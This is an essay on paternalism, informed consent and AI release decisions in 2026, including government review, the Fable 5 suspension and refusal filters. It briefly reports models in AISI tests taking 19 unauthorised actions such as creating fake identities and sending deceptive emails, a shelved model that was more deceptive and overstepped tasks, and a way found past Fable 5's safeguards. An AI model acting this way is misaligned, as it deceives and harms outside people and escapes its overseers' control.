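# Paternalism and informed risk acceptance in decisions to release AI models

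## Who reviews AI models and what they can withhold

Before an AI company releases a new model, it decides which of the model's abilities the public will get, and during 2026 the US government took a growing part in those decisions. Much of the concern is about abilities that could hurt many people at once, such as breaking into computer systems. Other abilities mainly endanger the person who asks for them, who may be an adult who understands the risk and accepts it. Refusing such a person for their own good is paternalism. Philosophers and lawmakers have long argued about whether paternalism is justified for drugs, motorcycle helmets and dangerous sports, and the same question now applies to AI models.

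A hypothetical retired pharmacist has a chronic illness that no longer responds to approved drugs. She wants an AI model to work out a dosing schedule for an experimental compound that she will take herself. She has read the published trials, she knows that models make mistakes, and she would sign a statement saying so. The company that runs the model has trained it to refuse such requests from everyone, so it refuses hers. May the company refuse her even though she would bear nearly all of the harm if the schedule were wrong?

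Suppose the same woman, equally well informed, wants the model to probe a hospital's computers for security holes. Her willingness to take a risk seems to matter much less here, because the patients would bear most of the risk and nobody has asked whether they accept it.

A review body is any group with power over whether or how a company releases a model, inside the company or in government. Withholding means blocking, delaying or removing a model, or one of its capabilities, so that users cannot get it. How selectively a review body can withhold depends on how the company releases the model.

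### Hosted models and published weights

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run and modify the model.

A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, which process every request, so the provider can add safeguards at each stage. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, runs separate filter programs called classifiers on what users send and what the model writes, and monitors accounts for signs of misuse, closing some of them. If a problem turns up after launch, the provider can change the model or withdraw it.

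Because the filters are separate programs, a provider can offer the same model with different filters to different people. For example, in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, switched off key cyber-safety classifiers when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking ability. It also gave the models internet access. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours. The institute was an expert user that had knowingly accepted models with fewer safeguards, but the actions affected people outside it.

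The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own or rented machines without sending requests through the developer's servers. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes how users gain privacy, a version that nobody else can change, and freedom to retrain the model as they like, while developers lose most of their ability to monitor use, intervene, or revoke access. It also notes that a malicious user can adapt the model unobserved.

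The same paper distinguishes release from access, which matters to a review body estimating how many people a decision will reach. A developer may publish weights that few people can use. In early 2025, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware required at least eight high-end graphics processors, even in a compressed format, at an upfront cost of about $200,000, not including servers. The figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was about $256,000. Most individuals cannot afford that, but they can rent such hardware by the hour, and DeepSeek had also published much smaller models, trained to imitate its larger one, that ran on a personal computer. Solaiman and colleagues add that a well-designed interface opens a model to people with little technical skill, including those who mean harm.

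Between keeping a model in-house and publishing its weights, a review body has several options, and it can combine them:

- It can delay the release, for example to give software makers time to repair weaknesses that the model can find.
- It can stage the release, starting with a small group and widening it as evidence comes in.
- It can restrict the model to selected users, such as security teams at banks and hospitals.
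- It can release the model to everyone and filter out one capability, which is what happened to the pharmacist.
- It can make a capability available on a condition, such as proof of age or profession. This is conditional access.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 combined three of these. On June 26, 2026, it gave the model to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the US government, and said it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress describes the episode in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* as government approval in all but name. Ordinary users who wanted GPT-5.6 on the first day had to wait at least twelve days.

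All of these options work well for a hosted model. A developer who releases open weights can still delay publication, share the weights privately first, or train the model to refuse certain requests. But once the weights are public, no one can recall the copies or check who is using them.

### Who decides, as of December 2026

The developer is the first to decide whether to release a model, and usually decides alone. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI could shelve it without a regulator's order. Its stated reason concerned hazards that users had not asked for,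 rather than a wish to protect users from their own choices.

The US government's role rests mainly on an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, security agencies use a classified procedure to test how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may volunteer such a model for government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release can come before the public launch.

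The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Earlier plans had pointed towards something stronger. According to Tech Policy Press's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had publicly compared the planned review to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. The lobbying firm BGR noted in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a rejected draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the signed version gives the government no veto over a launch and leaves the timing to developers.

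Officials agreed on a detailed framework with the leading companies at the White House on August 4 but declined to publish it, so users cannot look up the grounds on which reviewers might hold back a model. Outsiders know about it only through people familiar with the talks. By Nolan's account, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, although one of those people said that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and a mixed group of officials reviews them. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, which is odd because the open-weight releases of Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among those that worry Washington most. In September the policy group Americans for Responsible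 Innovation and its allies asked the president to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

People still disagree about how voluntary the framework is. Critics at the Center for American Progress regard it as a licensing system that Congress never approved. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, out of public access. The government therefore has at least one way to withhold a model without the developer's consent to a review.

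On September 29, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, which the White House lists as SpaceX, made a separate set of promises in an accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent committee of the board review the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it.

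The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review. The White House said the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The pledges were still voluntary as of December 6, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing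 their work. None of the five commitments gives an auditor the power to stop a release.

This arrangement may not last long. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It has asked for a report on three areas of risk: attacks on computer systems and essential services, biological and other technologies that people could use for good or harm, and "model control and accountability". The task force took up no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to the White House account that Stan cites in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

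### Amodei's proposal for a power to block releases

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models should have to pass technical tests and audits, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail. The June order disclaims that power. Amodei compares advanced models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which modern economies depend on but which can kill many people if badly designed. He would base the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft.

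The scheme would apply to models above a set amount of computing power. A qualified third party, either a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects, would test each model for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could stop a model only if it presented unacceptable risks in those four areas, and there would be protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to guard their models' weights against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

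Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported laws that require companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 no one knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real hazards. His main evidence that the dangers have now arrived is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. He adds that regulators may later need stronger measures if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

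All four risks fall mainly on the public. A person who uses a model to make a pathogen may well be in danger, but the reason to stop them is the danger to everyone else. The June order, with its threshold for cyber capability, also addresses risks to other people, as does most of the accord. So none of these texts covers the pharmacist's request. The refusal she received comes from a rule that the company wrote for itself, perhaps because of lawsuits or the chatbot laws that Duball reports state legislatures are working on. The aviation comparison is also complicated, because aircraft certification protects both people on the ground, who had no say in the flight, and passengers, who bought a ticket but could not inspect the plane.

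### Three things to ask about any refusal

The risk in the pharmacist's first request is largely self-regarding, meaning it falls mainly on the person who chooses it. Her second request poses a third-party risk, which falls on people who did not choose it. Many real requests mix the two. If she posts a dosing schedule online, it may reach a reader who knows far less than she does. A model good enough to design that schedule may also be good enough to design something more dangerous.

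Her acceptance of the risk may not be informed. She knows pharmacology and knows in general terms that models err, but she may not know how often this model errs on this compound, and its developer may not know either. A signed statement records that she agreed to something, but it is weaker evidence of what she understood than it seems.

A company that hosts a model can treat users differently. It could check the pharmacist's professional record and lift the filter for her account while leaving it in place for a sixteen-year-old. Whether it should do this, and how much privacy she would lose, are separate questions. A developer deciding whether to publish weights does not have this option, because the pharmacist and the sixteen-year-old would download the same file.

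## When withholding a capability is paternalism

Whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on the reason behind it. If the company refuses the pharmacist's dosing request because it fears for her health, the refusal is probably paternalistic, but the same refusal is not paternalistic if the company fears that her relatives will sue, even though she sees the same message. Two influential philosophical definitions of which acts and reasons count as paternalistic give different results for some of the decisions that AI companies make.

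### Two definitions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by leaving it undone, when:

1. this interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other person has not consented to it; and
3. the party does it only because it believes that this will make the other person better off, or will serve that person's interests or values.

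Dworkin calls the condition about liberty the trickiest. Threats, lies and imposed requirements clearly satisfy it. It is harder to judge when a father who doubts one child's skill with money leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has taken away. The pharmacist's case is similar if she has no legal claim to a company's help with her dosing.

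The condition about consent covers acting without a person's knowledge as well as overruling her objection. If a model gave the pharmacist a deliberately vague schedule and presented it as its best work, she would have no chance to object. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, forbids this. Claude may decline part of a task, but it has to make clear that it is not fully helping.

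Withholding a capability is not paternalistic if the user consented to it beforehand. *Paternalism* (Grill, 2012) uses the story of Odysseus, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas when he heard the Sirens. A gambler who asks a provider to block betting advice on her account makes a similar request. Accepting a provider's standard terms is weaker evidence of consent, since nobody can use the model without accepting them.

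*Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018) quotes a broader account that another philosopher, Seana Shiffrin, published in 2000. On her account, A acts paternalistically towards B when four conditions hold. A aims to affect B, or the area of life in which B rightly decides. A substitutes A's own judgment or action for B's. The matter concerns B's own interests, or something else that is rightly under B's control. And A does this because A thinks its own judgment is, or is likely to be, better than B's in some respect. Shiffrin objects to paternalism because it disrespects another person's capacity to run her own affairs. A can act paternalistically without limiting B's liberty, trying to benefit B, or exceeding A's own rights.

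Whether a release decision is paternalistic can depend on which of these definitions is used. Suppose a company leaves dosing advice out of its model because it thinks adults are bad at judging medical risk. This may not be paternalism under Dworkin's definition, because users may not have lost any liberty. It is paternalism under Shiffrin's, because the company has replaced its users' judgment with its own on a matter that is theirs to decide.

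Suppose a company removes an estate-planning feature because it expects users to leave their money to badly run charities. The company wants the money spent well and is not trying to make the users better off, so its decision doesn't meet Dworkin's condition about motive. Shiffrin would still call the removal paternalism, because people are entitled to decide where their own money goes.

The two accounts reverse their classifications when a company keeps sixteen-year-olds away from an AI companion for their own good. Dworkin's definition covers children, so it counts this as paternalism, which most people would think justified. Shiffrin's does not, because she reserves the word for treating competent adults like children. Groll notes that Shiffrin admits many readers will find this counterintuitive.

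The accounts agree on most decisions about adults, because reviewers who overrule people for their own good usually believe their own judgment is better. Dworkin's is easier for a review body to apply to itself, because the reviewers can ask whom they restricted and why without first settling which matters rightly belong to the user. Dworkin also prefers a definition that does not assume the act is wrong, so people who disagree about whether a refusal was justified can still agree on whether to call it paternalistic.

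### Restraining the developer to protect the user

When a government agency tells a company to leave dosing advice out of its model, it restrains the company to protect the pharmacist. This is impure paternalism. In pure paternalism, a rule restrains the same people it protects, as when a law makes motorcyclists wear helmets. Dworkin's essay *Paternalism*, from the early 1970s, gives professional licensing as an example of the impure form, since the law stops unlicensed practitioners from working in order to protect their would-be patients.

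Dworkin argues that stopping a company from harming its customers can be paternalism, even if an agency compares it to stopping a factory from polluting the air. Smokers can avoid the harm of cigarettes by not smoking, whereas people near a factory cannot avoid its smoke. Because harm from cigarettes requires "the active cooperation of the victim", he thinks it hypocritical to treat the two cases alike. He also suggests that impure paternalism may need stronger reasons than pure paternalism, because some of the people who lose liberty do not benefit. The pharmacist is like the smoker, since nothing happens to her unless she asks for the schedule and takes the compound, but the hospital patients in her second request are like the factory's neighbours.

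Grill points out that the buyer also loses out, since she cannot get what she wants. Grill adds that when one rule covers many people, a state may have to limit everyone's liberty to protect some. Restricting alcohol sales to protect people who become addicted, for example, affects everyone who drinks. Model filters often work this way. If a company refuses the pharmacist because less knowledgeable users would hurt themselves with the same answer, it acts paternalistically towards those users. This may be soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are not informed, competent and voluntary. The pharmacist's choice may be all three, but she is still denied the answer in order to protect the other users.

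### Declining to offer and forbidding others to offer

Groll compares two ways of keeping a friend away from a concert. Fatima's doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing within a year if she keeps going to loud shows without earplugs, and she has ignored them. In one version, her friend Rob hides her car keys, which is a textbook case of paternalism. In the other, Fatima needs to borrow Rob's car, and he hides his own keys for the same reason and with the same result, but she had no right to the car.

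A company that declines to offer a capability is like Rob hiding the keys to his own car. If the company is willing to offer it but the state forbids this, the state is like a third person who takes Rob's keys when he was happy to lend the car.

According to Grill, liberty is typically understood as having an adequate range of options. On that view, whether a company limits a user's liberty by refusing her depends on what else she can get. If one provider refuses the pharmacist and five comparable ones would help her, she has lost very little. If every provider with a good enough model refuses, she has lost the option, even though no company has taken anything that belonged to her. Her loss is then about as large as it would be under a legal ban, except that a new company could still decide to serve her, which a ban would prevent.

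Groll argues that Rob wrongs Fatima even when he hides his own keys, because competent adults have a right not to have others act solely for their good. He expects some readers to doubt that this right exists. He also notes that Rob's refusal may not be straightforwardly paternalistic if he mainly wants to avoid having a part in Fatima's injury. Similarly, a company may not want its product to help poison someone, even if it thinks the pharmacist is perfectly able to decide for herself.

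People often judge private paternalism less harshly than state paternalism. Birks (2021), in *Sex, Love, and Paternalism*, observes that a general principle against paternalism towards informed, competent people seems plausible for the state but mistaken in some private cases. Defenders of the principle must either give it up or explain what makes those cases different. A large AI company is hard to classify because it is private and can choose its own products but, unlike a private individual, it can decide for millions of people at once with one filter setting.

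It can also be unclear whether a company was willing to release a model. If OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 only because the government asked, the users who waited lost an option that OpenAI wanted to give them and legally could have.

### Other reasons for the same refusal

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others". In his essay, Dworkin splits this harm principle into two claims. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason for compulsion. The second, which defenders of paternalism reject, is that a person's own good is never a good enough reason.

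A reviewer can therefore defend a refusal more easily if it can point to someone else who might be hurt, and it nearly always can. Dworkin describes how the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a motorcycle helmet law because riders might become "public charges", supported at public expense. He thought this reasoning very dubious. By the same reasoning, any risk the pharmacist takes with her own body is also a risk to whoever pays for her care.

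Some refusals do not protect anyone. In one of Grill's examples, a person who wants to stop someone swearing may think it damages the swearer's character, which is moral paternalism, or only that it makes the world uglier, which is moralism. A review body that removes erotic conversation from a companion model could have either reason, or could be worried about users' mental health.

The wording of a refusal is poor evidence of the company's reason for it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted models' refusals by the explanation given and found that 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited a policy, 1% cited a lack of ability and 23% gave no explanation. The mix varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons 92% of the time, while 92% of GPT-4o's refusals had no explanation. The paper suggests that ethical wording shifts blame from the company's guidelines to the user's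 request. But an ethical reason could be danger to the user, danger to someone else or plain disapproval, so the pharmacist who is told that her request is unethical still does not know why the company made the rule.

Companies also protect themselves. A since-revised 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* listed among its goals preventing serious harm to "users or others" and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to weigh harms to users and third parties alongside reputational, legal, political and financial harms to the company.

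A company that refuses purely to avoid a lawsuit is protecting itself, so its refusal is not paternalistic. But the law behind the lawsuit may be. Dworkin's examples of paternalism include a rule that bars defendants who broke a safety statute from arguing that the injured person had accepted the risk. If a court would ignore the pharmacist's signed statement for a similar reason, the company is being cautious because of a decision legislators or judges made to protect her.

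### Four capabilities and a test

An emotionally intense companion is a model that plays the part of a friend or partner and expresses affection for the user. The user bears most of the risk. She may come to depend on the companion, spend more than she can afford, or withdraw from the people she knows. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes a dilemma in designing models for emotionally sensitive requests. A model that simply does what the user asks may enable harmful behaviour, while one that overrides her wishes undermines her autonomy and trust. Users who meet too many restrictions tend to leave or find a way around them.

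A reviewer that blocks such a companion to protect lonely adults is acting paternalistically. If the developer misleads its customers, for example about what the companion does with their secrets, the reviewer has a different reason to object. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) treats deception and exploitation as wrongs distinct from unjustified paternalism. A reviewer can stop a company from deceiving people without claiming to know better than they do how they should live.

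Frank advice on self-treatment also mainly endangers the user, as in the pharmacist's first request. But someone who treats an infection badly may pass it on, and a parent may try the advice on a child.

Nearly all of the harm from sexualised images of real people falls on the person shown, so it is that person's consent that matters, whatever risks the user is willing to take. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that an EU ban on apps that make such images applies from December 2, 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The EU added it to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July. Mill's principle supports such a ban without appealing to the user's own good.

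The ability to find software vulnerabilities helps both people who repair systems and people who attack them. A business that scans its own servers accepts the risk of crashing them, but an attacker's victims have not accepted any risk.

A review body can test its reasons for withholding a capability by asking whether it would still refuse if only the user could be hurt. Most reviewers would probably allow a model that could find flaws only in the user's own devices. The main argument against an image tool would disappear if it could alter only pictures of the adult using it. For AI companions and self-treatment advice, assuming that only the user could be hurt changes very little, because the user was already the person mainly at risk. A reviewer who would still refuse these has some reason other than harm to others.

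The reason for withholding a capability need not be paternalistic, so the review body should ask two more questions. Would it still refuse if nobody, including the user, could be hurt? If so, it may be enforcing morals. Would a guarantee against lawsuits change its mind? If so, it is protecting the company. If neither motive explains the refusal, the most likely remaining reason is the user's own good.

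Anthropic's guidance for Claude comes close to this test. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate "safety codes that protect others". Consent is one factor in how heavily Claude should weigh a harm, for example when a user wants information that could harm only that user. If someone chooses a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can express concern but should respect the decision. Claude should take more care in consumer products, where vulnerable people may be present. Under this guidance, the pharmacist has a fair case for getting an answer, at least if her plan is legal, but Claude makes the final judgment.

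Most real refusals have more than one reason, which makes it harder to say whether they are paternalistic. Grill's example is the law against drunk driving, which protects both drunk drivers and everyone else on the road. One approach is to decide whether the driver's own good must be the only reason for the law, the main reason, or a necessary one. Dworkin's definition requires it to be the only reason, though he wonders whether that is too strict. Another approach treats paternalism as a matter of degree. Some philosophers apply the word to reasons instead of laws, so they would call one argument for the drunk-driving law paternalistic but would not classify the law itself.

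The word "paternalism" is most useful to a review body when applied to reasons, because the body can examine its reasons separately. A committee can list its reasons for refusing the pharmacist, cross out those that concern her own good, and see whether the rest would be enough. Suppose the remaining reasons are that she might post the schedule online and that someone might sue. If the company lets its model discuss doses of ordinary medicines, which also carry those risks, these reasons are probably too weak to explain the refusal, and the committee is relying on its concern for her health. Outsiders can make the same comparison to help check whether a reviewer has misstated its motives.

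### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on June 12 it put export controls on both models.

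The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access on July 1.

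A programmer in Toronto might have been using Fable 5 to tidy up a payroll system, knowing that it could make mistakes and accepting the risk to her own work. The suspension took the model away from her for 19 days without her consent, so it meets Dworkin's conditions about consent and, arguably, liberty, but not his condition about motive. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors would get around the models' guardrails. That reason would not have applied if Fable 5 could have hurt only its users. The suspension was not paternalism on Shiffrin's account either, because nobody claimed to judge the programmer's own affairs better than she could.

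Her acceptance of the risk is therefore not an answer to the government's case, because she can give up a protection meant for her but not one meant for a hospital or a bank.

The stated reason for the order may not have been the only one. Bove describes months of friction between Anthropic and the administration, including a reported request that the company pull Fable 5 voluntarily. If the order was even partly meant to pressure Anthropic, it would be harder to justify, but it still would not be paternalism.

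Fable 5's filters have a similar drawback on a smaller scale. Anthropic set them to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Before restoring access, it added a new filter, which flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles it instead.

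A programmer whose harmless request is refused in this way may be fully competent and well informed. Anthropic refuses because its filters cannot reliably distinguish her from an attacker. The same reason applies even if she is testing her own laptop, since the company may be unable to confirm that she owns it.

Both the suspension and the safety margin burden innocent people to protect others, much as the police do when they close a street to search for a bomb. Showing that a user would be better off without the model does not justify this burden. The reviewer needs to show that the threat to others is serious, that the restriction reduces it, and that no lighter measure would work about as well. The reviewer should also end the restriction when the reason for it ends.

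The case for the suspension looks weak on some of these points. Anthropic reports that several less capable models could produce the results that had alarmed the government. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, although it says that government researchers who tested its old and new safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A narrower restriction may also have been possible. With some notice, the company might have found a way to check nationality, which would have let American users keep access, though the programmer in Toronto would still have lost it.

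The safety margin is easier to defend. It burdens each user much less than a suspension does, and Anthropic accepted the false alarms to make the model's other capabilities widely available. The company might otherwise have limited the whole model to selected partners, as it did with Mythos 5. Anthropic has promised to refine the filters, but its announcement does not include how many harmless requests they block, so outsiders cannot judge how large the burden is.

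## What counts as informed acceptance of an AI risk

The pharmacist offered to sign a statement saying she knows that AI models make mistakes. How much weight a review body should give it depends on whether it records informed acceptance, meaning a competent adult's voluntary agreement to bear a risk they understand. Medical ethics usually breaks informed consent into four conditions, which also work for AI:

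- Competence means that she can follow the relevant facts, reason about them and reach a decision.
- Disclosure means that whoever knows about the risk has told her what she needs in order to decide.
- Understanding means that she has taken this in and sees that it applies to her.
- Voluntariness means that the decision is her own, and that nobody has forced, deceived or manipulated her into it.

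A reviewer has some reason to step in if any of these conditions is missing, but the remedy depends on which one. A company can fix poor disclosure by telling users more, but more information would not help a user in the middle of a psychotic episode.

### Stopping people in order to inform them

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A bystander may grab him and pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because Mill takes liberty to mean doing what one wants, and the man does not want to end up in the water. But if the bridge might collapse but is not certain to, Mill says that only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think, others should warn him and let him cross.

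The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under soft paternalism, the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when it has to stop them briefly to find out whether it is voluntary. Feinberg thought ignorance, intoxication and mental illness could make a choice less voluntary, as threats do. He doubted that soft paternalism was really paternalism, since it protects people from choices that are not fully theirs. He rejected hard paternalism, which overrides informed, competent and voluntary choices for the chooser's own good.

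A company could apply soft paternalism to the pharmacist by holding back the dosing schedule for an hour while it showed her how often the model gets doses wrong and asked what she would do if the compound damaged her liver. If her answers made sense, it would give her the schedule. If no answer from her could end the restriction, the company would be overruling her, even if it called the hold temporary.

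Feinberg also imagined a patient who asks a doctor for a drug that the doctor believes will harm him. The patient might think the doctor has the facts wrong, or believe the doctor but want the drug anyway because he values the pleasure more than his health. A soft paternalist can side with the doctor about the facts, but has no such ground for overruling the patient about how much to value his health. So a reviewer needs to find out why the pharmacist disagrees. If she thinks the model never confuses milligrams with micrograms, she is mistaken and someone can correct her. If she knows that it sometimes does, and would rather take that chance than live with her illness, more information may not change her mind.

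### Knowing about a risk and agreeing to bear it

Courts have long distinguished knowing about a danger from agreeing to bear it. Under the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, a willing person suffers no legal wrong. In English law this is a complete defence, so a defendant who proves it pays nothing. The defendant must show that the injured person knew the nature and extent of the risk and also agreed, in words or by conduct, to give up any claim.

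In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver injured her instructor. He knew that learners crash, but he had asked about her insurance before agreeing to teach her, and the court held that he had not agreed to bear the loss himself. In *Morris v Murray* (1990), a man drove a drunk pilot to an airfield, helped him start the plane and flew with him. The plane crashed, and the Court of Appeal held that the passenger had accepted the risk. Acceptance also has limits, so a boxer who agrees to be punched has not agreed to be hit with an iron bar.

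Most people who use chatbots have seen a notice that the model can make mistakes. They therefore have some knowledge of the risk, but their continued use is weak evidence that they agreed to bear every loss that follows. A pharmacist who uses a chatbot for a difficult calculation might accept the risk of ordinary errors, but not of an error that the company had already found and decided not to mention.

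English courts are reluctant to find that workers agreed to dangers at work, because workers may lose their jobs if they refuse. Someone whose employer requires her to use an AI tool is in a similar position, even if she understands the tool well.

The maxim determines who pays after an injury. A review body decides whether to offer the capability at all, and a user's acceptance of the risk can count in that decision even if she keeps her right to sue. The pharmacist could accept the danger to her health and still expect compensation if the company was careless.

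### Competence and understanding at a distance

Adults are generally presumed competent unless there is evidence otherwise. A doctor who doubts a patient's competence can talk to her, notice that she is confused and ask her to come back tomorrow. A company that hosts a chatbot usually has only a user's messages and account details. Because the largest chatbots have so many users, even rare problems affect many people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, cites company data suggesting that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. The report puts this at roughly 490,000 people. It also cites research suggesting that people who are already vulnerable tend to use AI more heavily.

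Given these figures, a company cannot assume that every user who accepts a risk is able to judge it, and it may have trouble identifying those who cannot. But the figures do not justify treating the other 99.93% of users as incompetent.

Clicking "I agree" shows only that someone using the account pressed a button, not that she read the terms, which may place a warning about dangerous medical errors between paragraphs about billing and copyright. *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum* (2025) describes a proposal that companies should ask for consent rarely and make the risks vivid. A person who sees many consent boxes every day has little reason to read another, so a company that wants her to notice a serious warning should cut the trivial ones.

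A better test would have the pharmacist do something that requires understanding. Doctors sometimes ask patients to explain a procedure back in their own words. A company could show her a schedule with a planted tenfold error and see whether she catches it. Passing would be much stronger evidence of understanding than a click, though it would not show that she could catch every error.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a strong emotional attachment as proof of misunderstanding. One participant in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, described having feelings for a companion while knowing that it was not human and did not love them back. A reviewer may think the attachment unwise, but the participant understood the central fact about the companion.

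### Hazards that nobody has measured

Disclosure is hardest when the developer does not know the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and cannot give firm numerical assurances that it will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Standard tests can also miss errors that matter to users. In one study they describe, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Users shown only those scores would not have learned about the higher error rate.

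Testing a capability directly helps, but ruling out rare errors takes many tests. Suppose a company checks 300 of its model's dosing answers and finds no dangerous mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the company cannot confidently tell the pharmacist that the rate is much below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 answers without a dangerous mistake, all to questions similar to hers. For an experimental compound, few people may know the right answers.

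Economists often follow Frank Knight, who in 1921 used "risk" for cases with known odds and "uncertainty" for cases without them. A patient who takes a drug that causes liver failure in one person in 500 accepts known odds. The first human volunteer to take a new drug may know that liver failure is possible, but nobody can tell her how likely it is.

People can make an informed decision to accept a risk with unknown odds, provided they know that the odds are unknown. It helps if they know the worst that could happen to them. An explorer or a volunteer in a first-in-human drug trial knows that they could die, and can decide whether the voyage or the trial is worth that risk. If consent required a measured probability, that would rule out first-in-human trials, and therefore most new medicines.

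Informed acceptance is harder when nobody has thought of the kind of harm involved. Someone who agrees to "whatever happens" has not considered any particular harm, so her agreement is weaker evidence of what she is willing to bear. It may still be given some weight if the provider has told her everything it knows, including what it has not tested, and if she can stop when new evidence appears. Medical researchers give trial volunteers these protections by monitoring them, telling them about new dangers and letting them withdraw.

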